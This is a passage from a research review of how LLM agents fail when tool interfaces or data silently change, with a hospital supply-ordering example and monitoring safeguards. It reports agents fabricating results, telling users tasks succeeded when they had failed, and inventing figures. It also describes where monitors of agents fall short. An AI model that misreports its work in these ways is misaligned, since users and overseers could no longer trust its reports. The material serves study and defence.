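- Real change: the shop sells less, and the field holds 430. The agent should report a fall in sales.

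An agent receives exactly the same response whether the meaning of a tool's output has changed or the quantity it reports has really changed. The agent can tell the two apart only with other information, such as a note from the vendor or the individual sales.

### Renamed fields and longer tool lists

Chattopadhyay, Halder and Roy (2026), in *Robust Function Calling for LLM Agents Under Interface Drift*, tested Qwen3.5-9B, a small open model, on 300 requests from the DICE-BENCH benchmark and 200 from the BFCL benchmark. They put outdated field names into the tool descriptions, renamed arguments and added tools that resembled the right one. They deliberately kept the tools' behavior the same.

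After the drift, the model failed on 22 DICE-BENCH requests and 45 BFCL requests that it had previously handled correctly. A format checker, which compares each call with the current tool definition, found a fault in 20 of the 22 and in all 45. The checker sent the model a list of the errors, and the model tried once more. This fixed 19 of the 22 and 33 of the 45, and broke none of the calls that had stayed correct after the drift. Accuracy on all requests rose from 0.717 to 0.813 on DICE-BENCH and from 0.580 to 0.805 on BFCL. Some of this gain came from requests that the model had got wrong even before the drift. A second attempt without the list of errors helped very little.

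On DICE-BENCH, adding a single tool lowered accuracy by 0.047, while outdated descriptions lowered it by 0.013 and renamed arguments by only 0.007. *Action-Space Shaping for LLM Agents* (2026) reports a similar pattern for the larger Qwen3.5-27B. Changing how individual tools were presented lowered the success rate by at most 0.10, but some ways of regrouping the tools lowered it by between 0.26 and 0.67.

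Chattopadhyay and colleagues also compared their changes with 11 real entries in the changelogs of the payments company Stripe and the software company Notion. Nine were similar and two were larger restructurings. The sample is too small to show how often vendors change what a value means. A format checker would be little use against that kind of change. If a task manager reversed its priority scale, for example, a call with priority 1 would still be valid.

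### How training on fixed tools makes an agent fragile

An agent trained with only one set of tools can become more dependent on their names. Lv, Wu and colleagues (2026) trained the small model Qwen2.5-7B to answer questions about places in Beijing using 12 tools. One version learned by imitating correct examples, and another by reinforcement learning with a reward for correct answers. The team then altered the tools and tested the agents on 880 new questions.

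One change inserted only a "1" into the name of the tool for adult ticket prices. The table shows the accuracy of the version that learned by imitation.

| Training steps | Original name | Altered name |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 29.3% | 29.2% |
| 200 | 65.6% | 64.0% |
| 400 | 80.8% | 58.6% |
| 800 | 82.3% | 66.9% |

Training made the agent much better at the task but also caused a trivial name change to lower its accuracy. After 160 steps of reinforcement learning, by contrast, the name change did not lower accuracy.

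The imitating agent also had trouble when a tool's description included a change in meaning. In one test, a familiar tool kept its name but its new description excluded ticket prices from its uses, and accuracy fell by about half. In another, the description changed a tool's price multiplier from 0.5 to 0.1, and the agent often went back to 0.5. Reinforcement learning reduced these errors, but both versions of the agent did badly when the team reversed the order in which tools depended on each other.

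Lv and colleagues prevented much of the damage by varying the training data. When 30% of the examples contained altered names, unexpected responses or unsolvable tasks, the loss in the forbidden-tool test fell from about 50% to 4%.

### Explicit errors and plausible wrong values

*Loud Failures, Quiet Failures* (Kraishan, 2026) measured whether agents notice when a tool fails. The experiment used 24 multi-step tasks, such as booking travel or managing files, and six models: Claude Haiku 4.5 with and without extended reasoning, and similar pairs from DeepSeek and Qwen. In most of the 1,920 trials, software made one tool call return either an explicit error or a wrong value in the right format, such as a number that was 20% to 60% off. A separate language model judged whether the agent treated the result as a problem, and it agreed with a human reviewer in 86% of the cases that both coded.

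| What the tool returned | Trials | Agent treated it as a problem |
|---|---|---|
| A correct result | 306 | 26.8% |
| A plausible wrong value | 374 | 58.8% |
| An explicit error (all kinds) | 936 | 91.3% |
| An error caused by a renamed argument | 284 | 91.2% |

The 58.8% overstates how well agents recognise wrong values, because they also reported problems with 26.8% of correct results. If agents would report a problem 26.8% of the time whatever the tool returned, the wrong value changed their response in only 44% of the remaining cases (32.0 of 73.2 percentage points). For explicit errors, the same calculation gives 88%.

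The reasoning models were no more likely to recover than their counterparts. They detected problems 9.3 percentage points less often but changed their next action 10.4 points more often. Kraishan also told the two Claude models to check each result against expectations, which made no measurable difference.

Wrong values from tools rarely changed what the agents did to files or accounts. The final state matched that of a fault-free run in 60.4% of trials with wrong values, while two fault-free runs of the same task matched each other 63.3% of the time. But Kraishan's measure covers only the final state, so it misses cases where an agent repeated a wrong value to the user.

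Mazumder and Lia (2026), in *AgentCheck*, found the same weakness with other models. They tested five agents (Gemini 2.5 Flash in two setups, DeepSeek V4 Pro, Llama 3.3 70B and GPT-4.1 mini) on ten scenarios for each of 12 faults. All five passed all ten scenarios with a renamed or removed field. On average, they passed only 5.0 of the ten with outdated data, 5.2 with contradictory data, 4.6 with an answer to a different question and 4.2 with an empty result.

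In one scenario, five agents had to report India's current population, and the tool returned the outdated 2011 census figure of 1.21 billion instead of a 2024 estimate of 1.43 billion. The tool's response included the year, but three of the agents presented the old figure as current. The other two noticed the date and gave the newer figure.

A retry raised Llama's score on timeouts from three to ten out of ten, but its score on outdated data went from four to three. Mazumder and Lia wrote the data-quality scenarios themselves and treat these results as a hypothesis, since real faults may be easier or harder to spot.

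Agents may also fill the gaps in faulty data. In *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate* (2026), agents ended between 6% and 26% of runs with a fault by confidently reporting a result they had never obtained. The share rose to as much as 38% when the tool returned only part of the data. In these cases the agent had accepted the faulty data as soon as it arrived.

### Requests that a tool misunderstands

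In *SilentProbe*, Li, Guo and colleagues (2026) studied real commercial services, where an agent can fail by using the wrong word. One people-search service had a "department" field that accepted at least 18 values, but the field's description gave only one example, "executive". The service filed information security staff under "it", and a search for "security" returned no rows and no error.

Twelve models used this field in 88 scored attempts at tasks that needed an undocumented value, and all 88 failed. When the tool's definition listed the accepted values, none of 89 attempts failed.

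Agents rarely noticed that the service had misinterpreted their requests. Of 94 full runs that ended with no rows, the agent tried another value in only 11, and none of these recovered. In 41% of the 94, the agent told the user that no such people existed, and one model concluded that nobody works in human resources at US companies. In 12%, the agent invented a number.

A car-sales service caused a less obvious error. Its description gave the possible conditions as "used or new", although the service also accepted "cpo" for certified pre-owned cars. When the task asked for these, the models sent "used" in all 23 calls. The service returned 21 plausible rows for the wrong cars. Listing all the accepted values removed this error too.

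These interfaces did not change during the study, so it did not test drift directly. But a vendor that replaced its accepted values and described the new ones only by example would create the same problem. Li and colleagues also sent five services an argument that was not in the services' own definitions. Only one rejected it, and the other four ignored it and returned normal results. Whether a renamed argument causes an error, as it did in Kraishan's trials, therefore depends on the service.

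Li and colleagues are affiliated with Monid, the company whose platform they used to reach the services. The platform also limited which services they could test, so the failure rates may not hold for commercial services in general.

### Checking a wrong result

In *When Tools Silently Lie*, Tao and Yin (2026) tested agents that answer questions about data tables. They altered what a tool returned but left the table unchanged, so an agent could still find the right answer in the original rows. In one kind of alteration, the tool returned an outdated data dictionary, which gave a column's old meaning.

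When GPT-5.4-mini answered 118 questions, these alterations lowered its success rate by 26 to 39 percentage points, depending on the software framework that ran the agent. The next table averages over nine combinations of framework and model, including Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Qwen3.6-35B. The last column covers only runs in which the agent received altered data.

| What the software altered | Success rate | Agent looked at the data again |
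|---|---|---|
| The size of a total | 0.50 | 21% |
| The label on a value | 0.59 | 21% |
| The data dictionary (outdated column meanings) | 0.65 | 67% |
| The meanings of two columns (swapped) | 0.96 | 46% |

In a third of the runs with an outdated dictionary, the agents accepted the wrong conclusion without checking. They did much better with swapped columns, where their success rate was 0.96, but that figure may overstate their performance because the success rates include runs in which the agent never received altered data. Most of the tables also had fewer than a dozen rows, and checking a real database would take more work.

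A second attempt helped only if it could read correct data. Claude Haiku 4.5 succeeded in 89% of tasks with one attempt and in all of them with a second, independent attempt. The second attempt could read the true values because the software had altered only the first eligible result. In a smaller experiment, retries succeeded in 48 of 48 cases with correct data and in none of 48 when every relevant value was still wrong. A lasting recording change is like the case where the values were still wrong, because the tool returns the same misleading result each time.

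Some agents also kept a wrong answer after checking it. When the software could alter results repeatedly, this happened in 101 of 1,572 runs. In 78 of those runs, every relevant check had also returned altered data.

### When an agent's own experience is out of date

After a tool changes, an agent that remembers how it used the tool can do worse than one that has never used it. Xu and colleagues built a calendar, a task list and a mail client, each in two versions that differed in one detail. An agent completed one task and then a similar one, either on the same version or after a silent switch to the other. The services accepted outdated calls without returning an error. The table shows how often six models succeeded at the second task, compared with agents that had done no earlier task.

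| Documentation | No earlier task | Earlier task on the same version | Earlier task on the other version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gives the range of a number but not its meaning | 63% | 100% | 23% |
| Complete | 88–100% | 100% | 26–49% |

In one case, the calendar tool's "attendees" field became "guests". The tool's current definition listed "guests", but the agent copied "attendees" from its earlier call. The calendar stored the event with no participants, and the agent told the user it had scheduled the meeting. Agents with complete documentation reported success in 347 of 348 failed runs.

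Experienced agents had mostly stopped checking the documentation. At most 6% searched it before making their first change, whether or not their experience was still valid. Telling them that the service had been updated barely helped.

When the documentation was incomplete, every agent with outdated experience first used the old meaning. The 23% that succeeded must have corrected their entries afterwards, which they could do because the services let them read back what they had stored.

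### Agents compared with fixed classifiers

A language model's main advantage over a fixed classifier is that it can read labels. After the Boston hospital's software switch, a language model could have read "heart rate" beside both the old and new item numbers. The random forest did much worse after the switch, but renaming arguments barely affected Qwen3.5-9B. The two tests are not directly comparable, but they suggest that renaming is a much smaller problem for a model that reads descriptions.

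An agent can also use general knowledge, as two did when they noticed the date on India's census. It can ask for more data or look up the documentation, while a classifier has to score whatever it receives.

An agent may read that a value's meaning has changed and still misuse the value. For example, if a laboratory tool labels a glucose value of 20 as millimoles per litre, an agent may convert it to the older unit incorrectly. *Understanding and Mitigating Hallucination Escape in Tool-Using LLM Agents* (2026) tested a method that increases models' attention to the current tool definition. When the interface changed, the method reduced wrong choices of tool by 14 to 16 percentage points but wrong values by less than one point. Changes of unit or encoding were the hardest kind.

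If the tool leaves out the unit, the agent has little advantage over the classifier. The same is true when the hypertension flag is redefined, because the agent usually handles one patient at a time and sees the same word as before.

An agent can also do harm that a classifier cannot, because it may explain a wrong value convincingly or write it into another system rather than just return a wrong score. Memory can make an agent behave like a fixed classifier, because the agent applies what it learned from the old interface and ignores the new description. In the calendar example, by contrast, the agent with no experience read the word "guests" and used it.

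None of these experiments tested the strongest models of late 2026. Qwen2.5-7B and GPT-4o-mini date from 2024, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash date from 2025, and newer models such as DeepSeek V4 Pro, GPT-5.4-mini and Claude Sonnet 4.6 are still behind the leaders.

Better models will probably cope well with interface drift. The changes that hurt Qwen3.5-9B on BFCL lowered GPT-4o-mini's accuracy only from 0.865 to 0.840. Better models may also be harder to mislead with wrong data. Using the same framework on Tao and Yin's numerical tasks, Claude Sonnet 4.6 succeeded in 68% of altered cases and GPT-5.4-mini in 32%.

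Progress seems less likely where the interface leaves out information the agent needs. Li and colleagues found that failures on undocumented values did not depend on a model's size or price. A stronger agent might try more values before giving up, but only if it first suspected that an empty result was wrong.

The experiments by Xu and colleagues, from November 2026, are among the newest and used recent models, including DeepSeek-V4-Flash and Qwen3.8-Flash. These are not the strongest models available, so whether the leading models would also repeat an outdated call when they can see the tool's new definition remains untested.

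## Monitoring that would catch such changes in AI agents

Agents often accept plausible wrong values from their tools, so operators also need checks outside the agent. Suppose a hospital uses an agent to reorder supplies. Every morning, the agent gets the "quantity" of each product from a stock tool. If the quantity of cannulas, the thin tubes that nurses insert into veins, is below 300, the agent orders enough to bring it up to 1,000. The hospital uses 100 cannulas a day, so the agent orders about 700 once a week.

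One night, the vendor changes "quantity" from single items to boxes of 50. The storeroom holds 600 cannulas, but the tool now returns 12. The order form still counts single items, so the agent orders 988 cannulas. They arrive the next day, when the tool returns 29 and the agent orders another 971. In the first week it orders about 6,600 cannulas instead of 700. It stops ordering only after 20 daily orders, when the hospital holds 300 boxes, or 15,000 cannulas.

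### Format checks and stated assumptions

A format check would not catch this change, because 12 is a valid whole number in a field with the right name. In *Skill Drift Is Contract Violation*, Fan, Tian and colleagues (2026) instead propose checking the assumptions in an agent's skills, which are written procedures that it reuses for tasks such as deploying a website. Their monitor, SkillGuard, uses a language model to pick out the assumptions that a procedure depends on, such as the version of a package it installs, and raises an alarm only when a change violates one of those assumptions. It ignores a version number in a comment, because changing that number does not affect how the procedure works.

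SkillGuard's benchmark contains 281 changes that made a skill out of date and 599 controls that did not. In 250 of the controls, a real value had changed without affecting the procedure. SkillGuard raised no false alarms on the 599 controls. Simpler software that tested every web address and version number had a false-alarm rate of 40% and detected 30% of the changes that made a skill out of date. SkillGuard detected 76% of these changes with the best of five language models and 24% with the worst. The 76% is imprecise because the breakdown by type of change suggests that it represents 32 of only 42 cases.

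In that test, SkillGuard received a list of the old and new values. Fan and colleagues also ran it on 49 real skills without such a list. It flagged 14 skills, including 12 of the 22 with a confirmed change (86% precision, 55% recall). Reviewers later decided that the other two were also out of date.

Even if the supply agent's instructions stated that "quantity" counts single items, SkillGuard probably couldn't check that assumption, because it relies on public sources such as package registries and web addresses. If the stock tool's description gives the unit, the hospital could compare the description with a saved copy each morning and notice the change before the first order. This check would fail if the vendor changed the numbers but not the description. Fan and colleagues acknowledge that SkillGuard can miss assumptions that only show up when the procedure runs.

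A precise alarm also makes the repair easier. A language model repaired 25 of 32 skills in one round when it was told which assumption had failed, but only 2 of 20 when it was told just that the skill was out of date. With a plain description of the change, it repaired 12 of 20, which is not significantly worse than SkillGuard's result. An alarm for the supply agent should therefore report that "quantity" is now a number of boxes, not just that the tool has changed.

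### Tests written from a release note

Suppose the vendor does announce the change, and a language model rewrites the agent's reordering program to account for it. The hospital can test the new program before using it, but the choice of test matters a lot.

Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Accepted but Wrong*, studied 60 documented changes in Python, Node.js (which runs JavaScript programs) and the database program SQLite, each of which affected a program that had worked before the upgrade. In the main experiments, each repair combined code fragments from a fixed menu, so the team could run every possible repair and count how many wrong ones passed a given test. Tests on typical inputs let through 41.0% of the wrong repairs, averaged over 52 tasks. Adding one edge input, written from the release note to exercise the documented change, cut this to 6.5%. The tests still blocked only 1.0%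 of correct repairs.

Tests on typical inputs miss a change when the old and new versions handle those inputs the same way. For instance, a newer version of Python adds decimal numbers more accurately, so its totals may no longer match those a company has stored. In the task based on this change, the unrepaired program still passed on the typical input and failed only on the edge input. In 18 of the 52 tasks, tests on typical inputs could not show that the unrepaired program was wrong.

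The same could happen with the stock tool if a tester picks an infusion pump that comes one to a box, or a product that is out of stock. The quantity is then the same in items and in boxes, so even the old program passes. The release note specifies testing with a product that has several items in a box.

Testing one such product may not be enough to catch a wrong repair. A program that multiplies every quantity by 50 would pass with cannulas and fail with gloves in boxes of 100. To measure this weakness, Chen and colleagues added wrong repairs that matched the old program's output on typical inputs. Of 297 such repairs, 31 also passed the edge input. Some contained a number close to the right one, and others handled only part of the range that the change affected. Only 10 of the 31 also passed up to three extra inputs from a language model.

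That language model, GPT-5.6-luna, was given the release note but not the program. When only its inputs were used, 7.0% of the wrong repairs in the original menu were released, almost as good a result as with the researchers' edge input. Letting the model discard inputs for which it judged that the old output no longer applied raised the share to 15.7%, because it tended to discard the inputs that revealed the change. Inputs from two smaller models did not meet the researchers' criteria.

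The edge input helped less with whole programs written by the strongest model tested. The table covers incorrect programs that ran without an error on the typical input.

| Model that wrote the program | Wrong programs | Share passing typical inputs | Share also passing the edge input |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-20b | 43 | 0.517 | 0.114 |
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 65 | 0.653 | 0.113 |
| GPT-5.6-luna | 23 | 0.713 | 0.481 |

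GPT-5.6-luna made fewer mistakes than gpt-oss-20b, but they were harder to catch, possibly because it handles the obvious part of a change correctly and fails only in cases that a single test rarely reaches. With the edge input, 5.8% of its attempts still ended with a wrong program being released, compared with 2.9% for gpt-oss-20b, partly because 30% of gpt-oss-20b's answers were not usable programs. GPT-5.6-luna is a low-cost model, and its 23 wrong programs involved only nine documented changes, so it is unclear how well the edge input would work with the leading models.

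These tests need the old version of the software, which supplies the correct outputs. Vendors of online tools usually replace the old version, and Chen and colleagues did not test online tools. The hospital could instead save examples of what the agent used to do. If 600 cannulas in stock led to no order before the change, the same stock should lead to no order afterwards. This would catch a faulty repair before it caused any orders, but if the vendor doesn't announce the change, there is no release note to write a test from.

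### Rechecking what the agent remembers

An agent that stores conclusions from earlier tasks can also store the facts behind them, and check those facts before it acts. Ren and Zhang (2026), in *When Nothing Announces the Change*, give the example of an agent that repays a friend for dinner. It looks up the friend's phone number, finds the matching payment account and remembers the account. If the number later passes to someone else and the agent relies on its memory, it pays a stranger.

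Their remedy is to attach a "certificate" to each stored conclusion, listing a few read-only queries and the results they gave when the agent reached the conclusion. Before the agent reuses the conclusion, software runs the queries again. If any result differs, the agent has to solve the task from scratch.

Ren and Zhang tested this on 700 tasks in simulated apps for payments, email, music and similar uses. The agent did each task six times, and the researchers silently changed the apps' data after the third attempt.

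| Memory | Success after the change | Cost per success |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.689 | 219 |
| Stored conclusions | 0.184 | 379 |
| Stored conclusions with certificates | 0.706 | 163 |

Agents with certificates succeeded only slightly more often than agents with no memory, but scored about a quarter lower on an index of resource use that combines model calls, tool calls and the amount of text processed. Certificates also prevented serious errors. In tasks that required an action, such as a payment, the agent without certificates acted on the wrong target in 143 of 849 attempts after the change, compared with one attempt with certificates.

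The software rejected all 537 certificates that the change had made invalid. In a separate test with changes to unrelated data, it wrongly rejected none of 3,271. But a certificate protects only against changes to the facts it lists. A certificate for the most-played song, for example, might list the play counts of the top three songs. When the researchers moved an item from further down a list to first place, these short certificates missed the change in all 18 tasks. Checking the whole list detected the change in all 18 but took three times as many tool calls.

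The researchers changed the data in the apps but never changed what a field meant, so the results do not directly apply to the supply agent. Suppose the agent had stored the conclusion "no order needed" with the fact that the quantity was 600. The certificate would fail when the tool returned 12, but the agent would then start again, misread 12 as single items and order 988.

A certificate would be more useful if it recorded the meaning of the field. It could store the tool's description of "quantity", or the result for a product whose true stock never changes. If the check failed, the agent would have to stop and ask for help, because solving the task again would repeat the error.

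### A second model that checks the agent's claims

The hospital could also have a second model review each order. *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate* tested a monitor that combines ordinary code with a stronger language model. The code checks that the figures in the agent's answer appear in some tool output, and recomputes sums, averages and counts. Once an error has appeared, the language model reviews the agent's steps. It also checks that the final answer addresses the task. If a check fails, the agent gets one chance to revise its answer.

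In 2,100 runs with faulty tools, this monitor cut fabricated answers from 17.3% to 10.8% and raised correct ones from 45.6% to 56.3%. An earlier version relied on the language model alone to judge whether an answer was fabricated. Of the 118 answers that version rejected, 46 were wrong and 39 were correct.

The monitor reduced fabrication much less when a tool returned only part of the data without an error. Fabrication in those runs fell from 38.3% to 32.1%, and it was 40.7% with the code checks alone. The monitor never acted in 224 of 324 such runs, because it starts to review an agent's steps only after an error. The code checks could not help much either, since an answer calculated from half the rows agrees with the rows the agent received.

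The supply agent's orders would pass these checks for the same reason. The tool did return 12, and 1,000 minus 12 is 988. The monitor would probably approve all 20 orders because it compares the agent's claims with the tool's output, not with the stock in the storeroom.

Written reasoning gives an agent some chance of detecting a problem itself. When the researchers prevented agents from writing out their reasoning before acting, fabrication with partial data rose from 38% to 52%. Telling agents not to make up values did not reduce fabrication. But an agent can recognize a quantity of 12 as suspicious only if it has yesterday's quantity of 700 to compare it with. A second model with access to past quantities could check whether such a fall was plausible, but the study did not test this.

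### Reference products

Hospitals can already use the safeguards that seem best suited to a change of meaning for clinical models, but there is less evidence for using them with agents. Fan and colleagues simulated running each skill in full, which detected every change without a false alarm, but they treat this as an upper bound because it assumes a complete working environment.

For the stock tool, the hospital could create a test product with a fixed stock of 200 items in boxes of 20, and have software request its quantity each morning before the agent starts. After the change, the tool would return 10, the number of boxes, instead of 200, and the hospital could stop the agent before its first order. This check needs no language model or announcement from the vendor. It fails if the test product comes one to a box, or if the vendor's software treats test products differently from real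 ones.

The hospital could also have the agent carry out a complete order for the invented product in a test mode. This would reveal faults in the agent's memory or instructions as well as in the tool. But agents do not behave the same way every time. If the agent normally gets the test order right 95% of the time, one test a day would cause a false alarm about every 20 days. Running the test twice each morning, and raising an alarm only if both runs fail, would reduce false alarms to about one every 400 days, provided the failures are independent.

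### Comparison with a second source

The hospital's delivery and usage records give another estimate of the stock:

today's stock = yesterday's stock + deliveries − items used.

On the morning of the change, the formula gives 700 + 0 − 100 = 600, but the tool returns 12, so the hospital would notice before the first order. It would also notice if cannulas came in packs of two, because the tool would return 300 instead of 600, and a few unrecorded items could not explain such a large difference.

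The records should come from a different system. Suppose the same vendor supplies all three figures and changes them to boxes on the same night. On the first morning, the formula gives 700 + 0 − 2 = 698 because yesterday's stock is still in single items, so the tool's figure of 12 still triggers an alarm. On the second morning, if the hospital has placed no orders, the formula gives 12 + 0 − 2 = 10, which matches the tool's figure. Staff who dismissed the first alarm as a glitch would not get another. Comparing the tool's figure with supplier invoices or an occasional hand count would still reveal the error.

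A second source can also catch changes that a reference product misses. For example, if the tool stopped counting cannulas stored on the wards, the invented reference product's quantity would stay the same because it has no ward stock. The main drawback is that someone has to keep a second set of records accurate enough to compare.

### Tracking orders and totals

Monitoring what the agent does can reveal a problem even if every input looks valid. In the cancer clinics described earlier, the number of high-risk patients fell visibly although AUROC hardly moved. The supply agent normally orders cannulas once a week, so a second order the next day would be a clear warning, but by then the first order of 988 would already have arrived. Normal orders are close to 700 cannulas, so a limit of 900 per order would have blocked the first order without blocking normal ones.

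The hospital would need to track each product separately, because a change to one product would barely affect the total number of orders. If the hospital stocks 400 products and orders each about once a week, the agent places about 57 orders a day. If the tool changed all its quantities to boxes at once, the agent might place several hundred orders on the first morning, an obvious jump. But if only cannulas changed, the daily total would rise from about 57 to about 58.

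Small changes are also hard to detect from order counts. With packs of two, the agent would read 600 cannulas as 300 and place its next order about three days early. After that, it would again order about 700 a week, because orders have to match use in the long run. The order rate would look normal even though the hospital would permanently hold about 300 more cannulas than intended.

A change in the opposite direction gives less time to react. Suppose the agent was set up to count boxes, and the tool starts to report single items. The agent then treats the hospital's stock as 50 times larger than it is and stops ordering. A monitor would detect the missing order after about a week, when the hospital had three days' supply left. For products ordered only once a month, this would take longer, so a reference product or a second source is safer.

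### How long silent failures last

*Evaluation Blindness* (Bajaj, 2026) collects 50 failures of AI systems and estimates how long each took to detect. The median was 2 hours for infrastructure failures, such as servers running out of memory, and 48 hours for integration failures, which arise where a model connects to the software around it. It was 72 hours for safety and compliance failures, 120 hours for changes in a model's behaviour and 720 hours for faults in the evaluation itself. Of 36 failures from public records, 19 were silent, meaning no alert fired and someone found the problem through an audit, a manual review or a user's complaint.

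The change in the stock tool fits best among the integration failures. After 48 hours, the supply agent would have placed two orders totaling 1,959 cannulas. After 720 hours (30 days), it would already have stopped ordering on its own, with about five months' supply in the storeroom.

These times are only a rough guide. The other 14 failures are composites that Bajaj constructed from patterns seen in companies. Some categories contain few public cases, including four for changes in a model's behaviour and five for evaluation. Bajaj labelled all the cases alone. A second person classified 20 of them and agreed every time, but did not check the detection times. The public cases come from sources such as court documents, regulatory filings and news reports, so they are mostly severe. The collection cannot include failures that nobody has noticed, and adding them would probably make the typical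 delay longer.

For integration failures, Bajaj recommends, among other things, tracking how often tool calls succeed. This would miss the change, because every call to the stock tool would succeed both before and after it. Bajaj also recommends comparing a system's recent outputs with a baseline, which is closer to counting orders and would be more likely to catch the change. The paper does not test either recommendation.

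### Safeguards for each kind of change

The next table applies these safeguards to the seven kinds of recording change. The third column lists safeguards that researchers have tested on a similar change, though not on a stock tool. The last column is inferred from the clinical evidence.

| Recording change | Example in the stock tool | Supported by experiments | Supported by reasoning only |
|---|---|---|---|
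| Renamed | "Quantity" becomes "on_hand". | Format check, which found most faulty calls after interface drift | Reference product |
| Split or merged | Ward and storeroom stock get separate fields. | Check of stated assumptions, which caught 3 of 5 schema changes for Fan and colleagues | Second source |
| Redefined | "Quantity" now leaves out items reserved for surgery. | Edge input from a release note, as Chen and colleagues tested on local software | Second source; reference product with some reserved items |
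| Rescaled | "Quantity" changes from single items to boxes. | None | Edge input if the vendor announces the change; reference product; second source; order tracking for large changes |
| Recorded at a different time | The tool updates stock overnight instead of after each use. | None | Check of the time of the last update; second source |
| No longer recorded, or filled by a default | The tool returns 0 when it has no count. | Second model, with a small effect on partial data in *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate* | Count of zeros; second source |
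| Recorded for different people (here, different stock) | The tool stops counting items on the wards. | None | Second source, such as a hand count |
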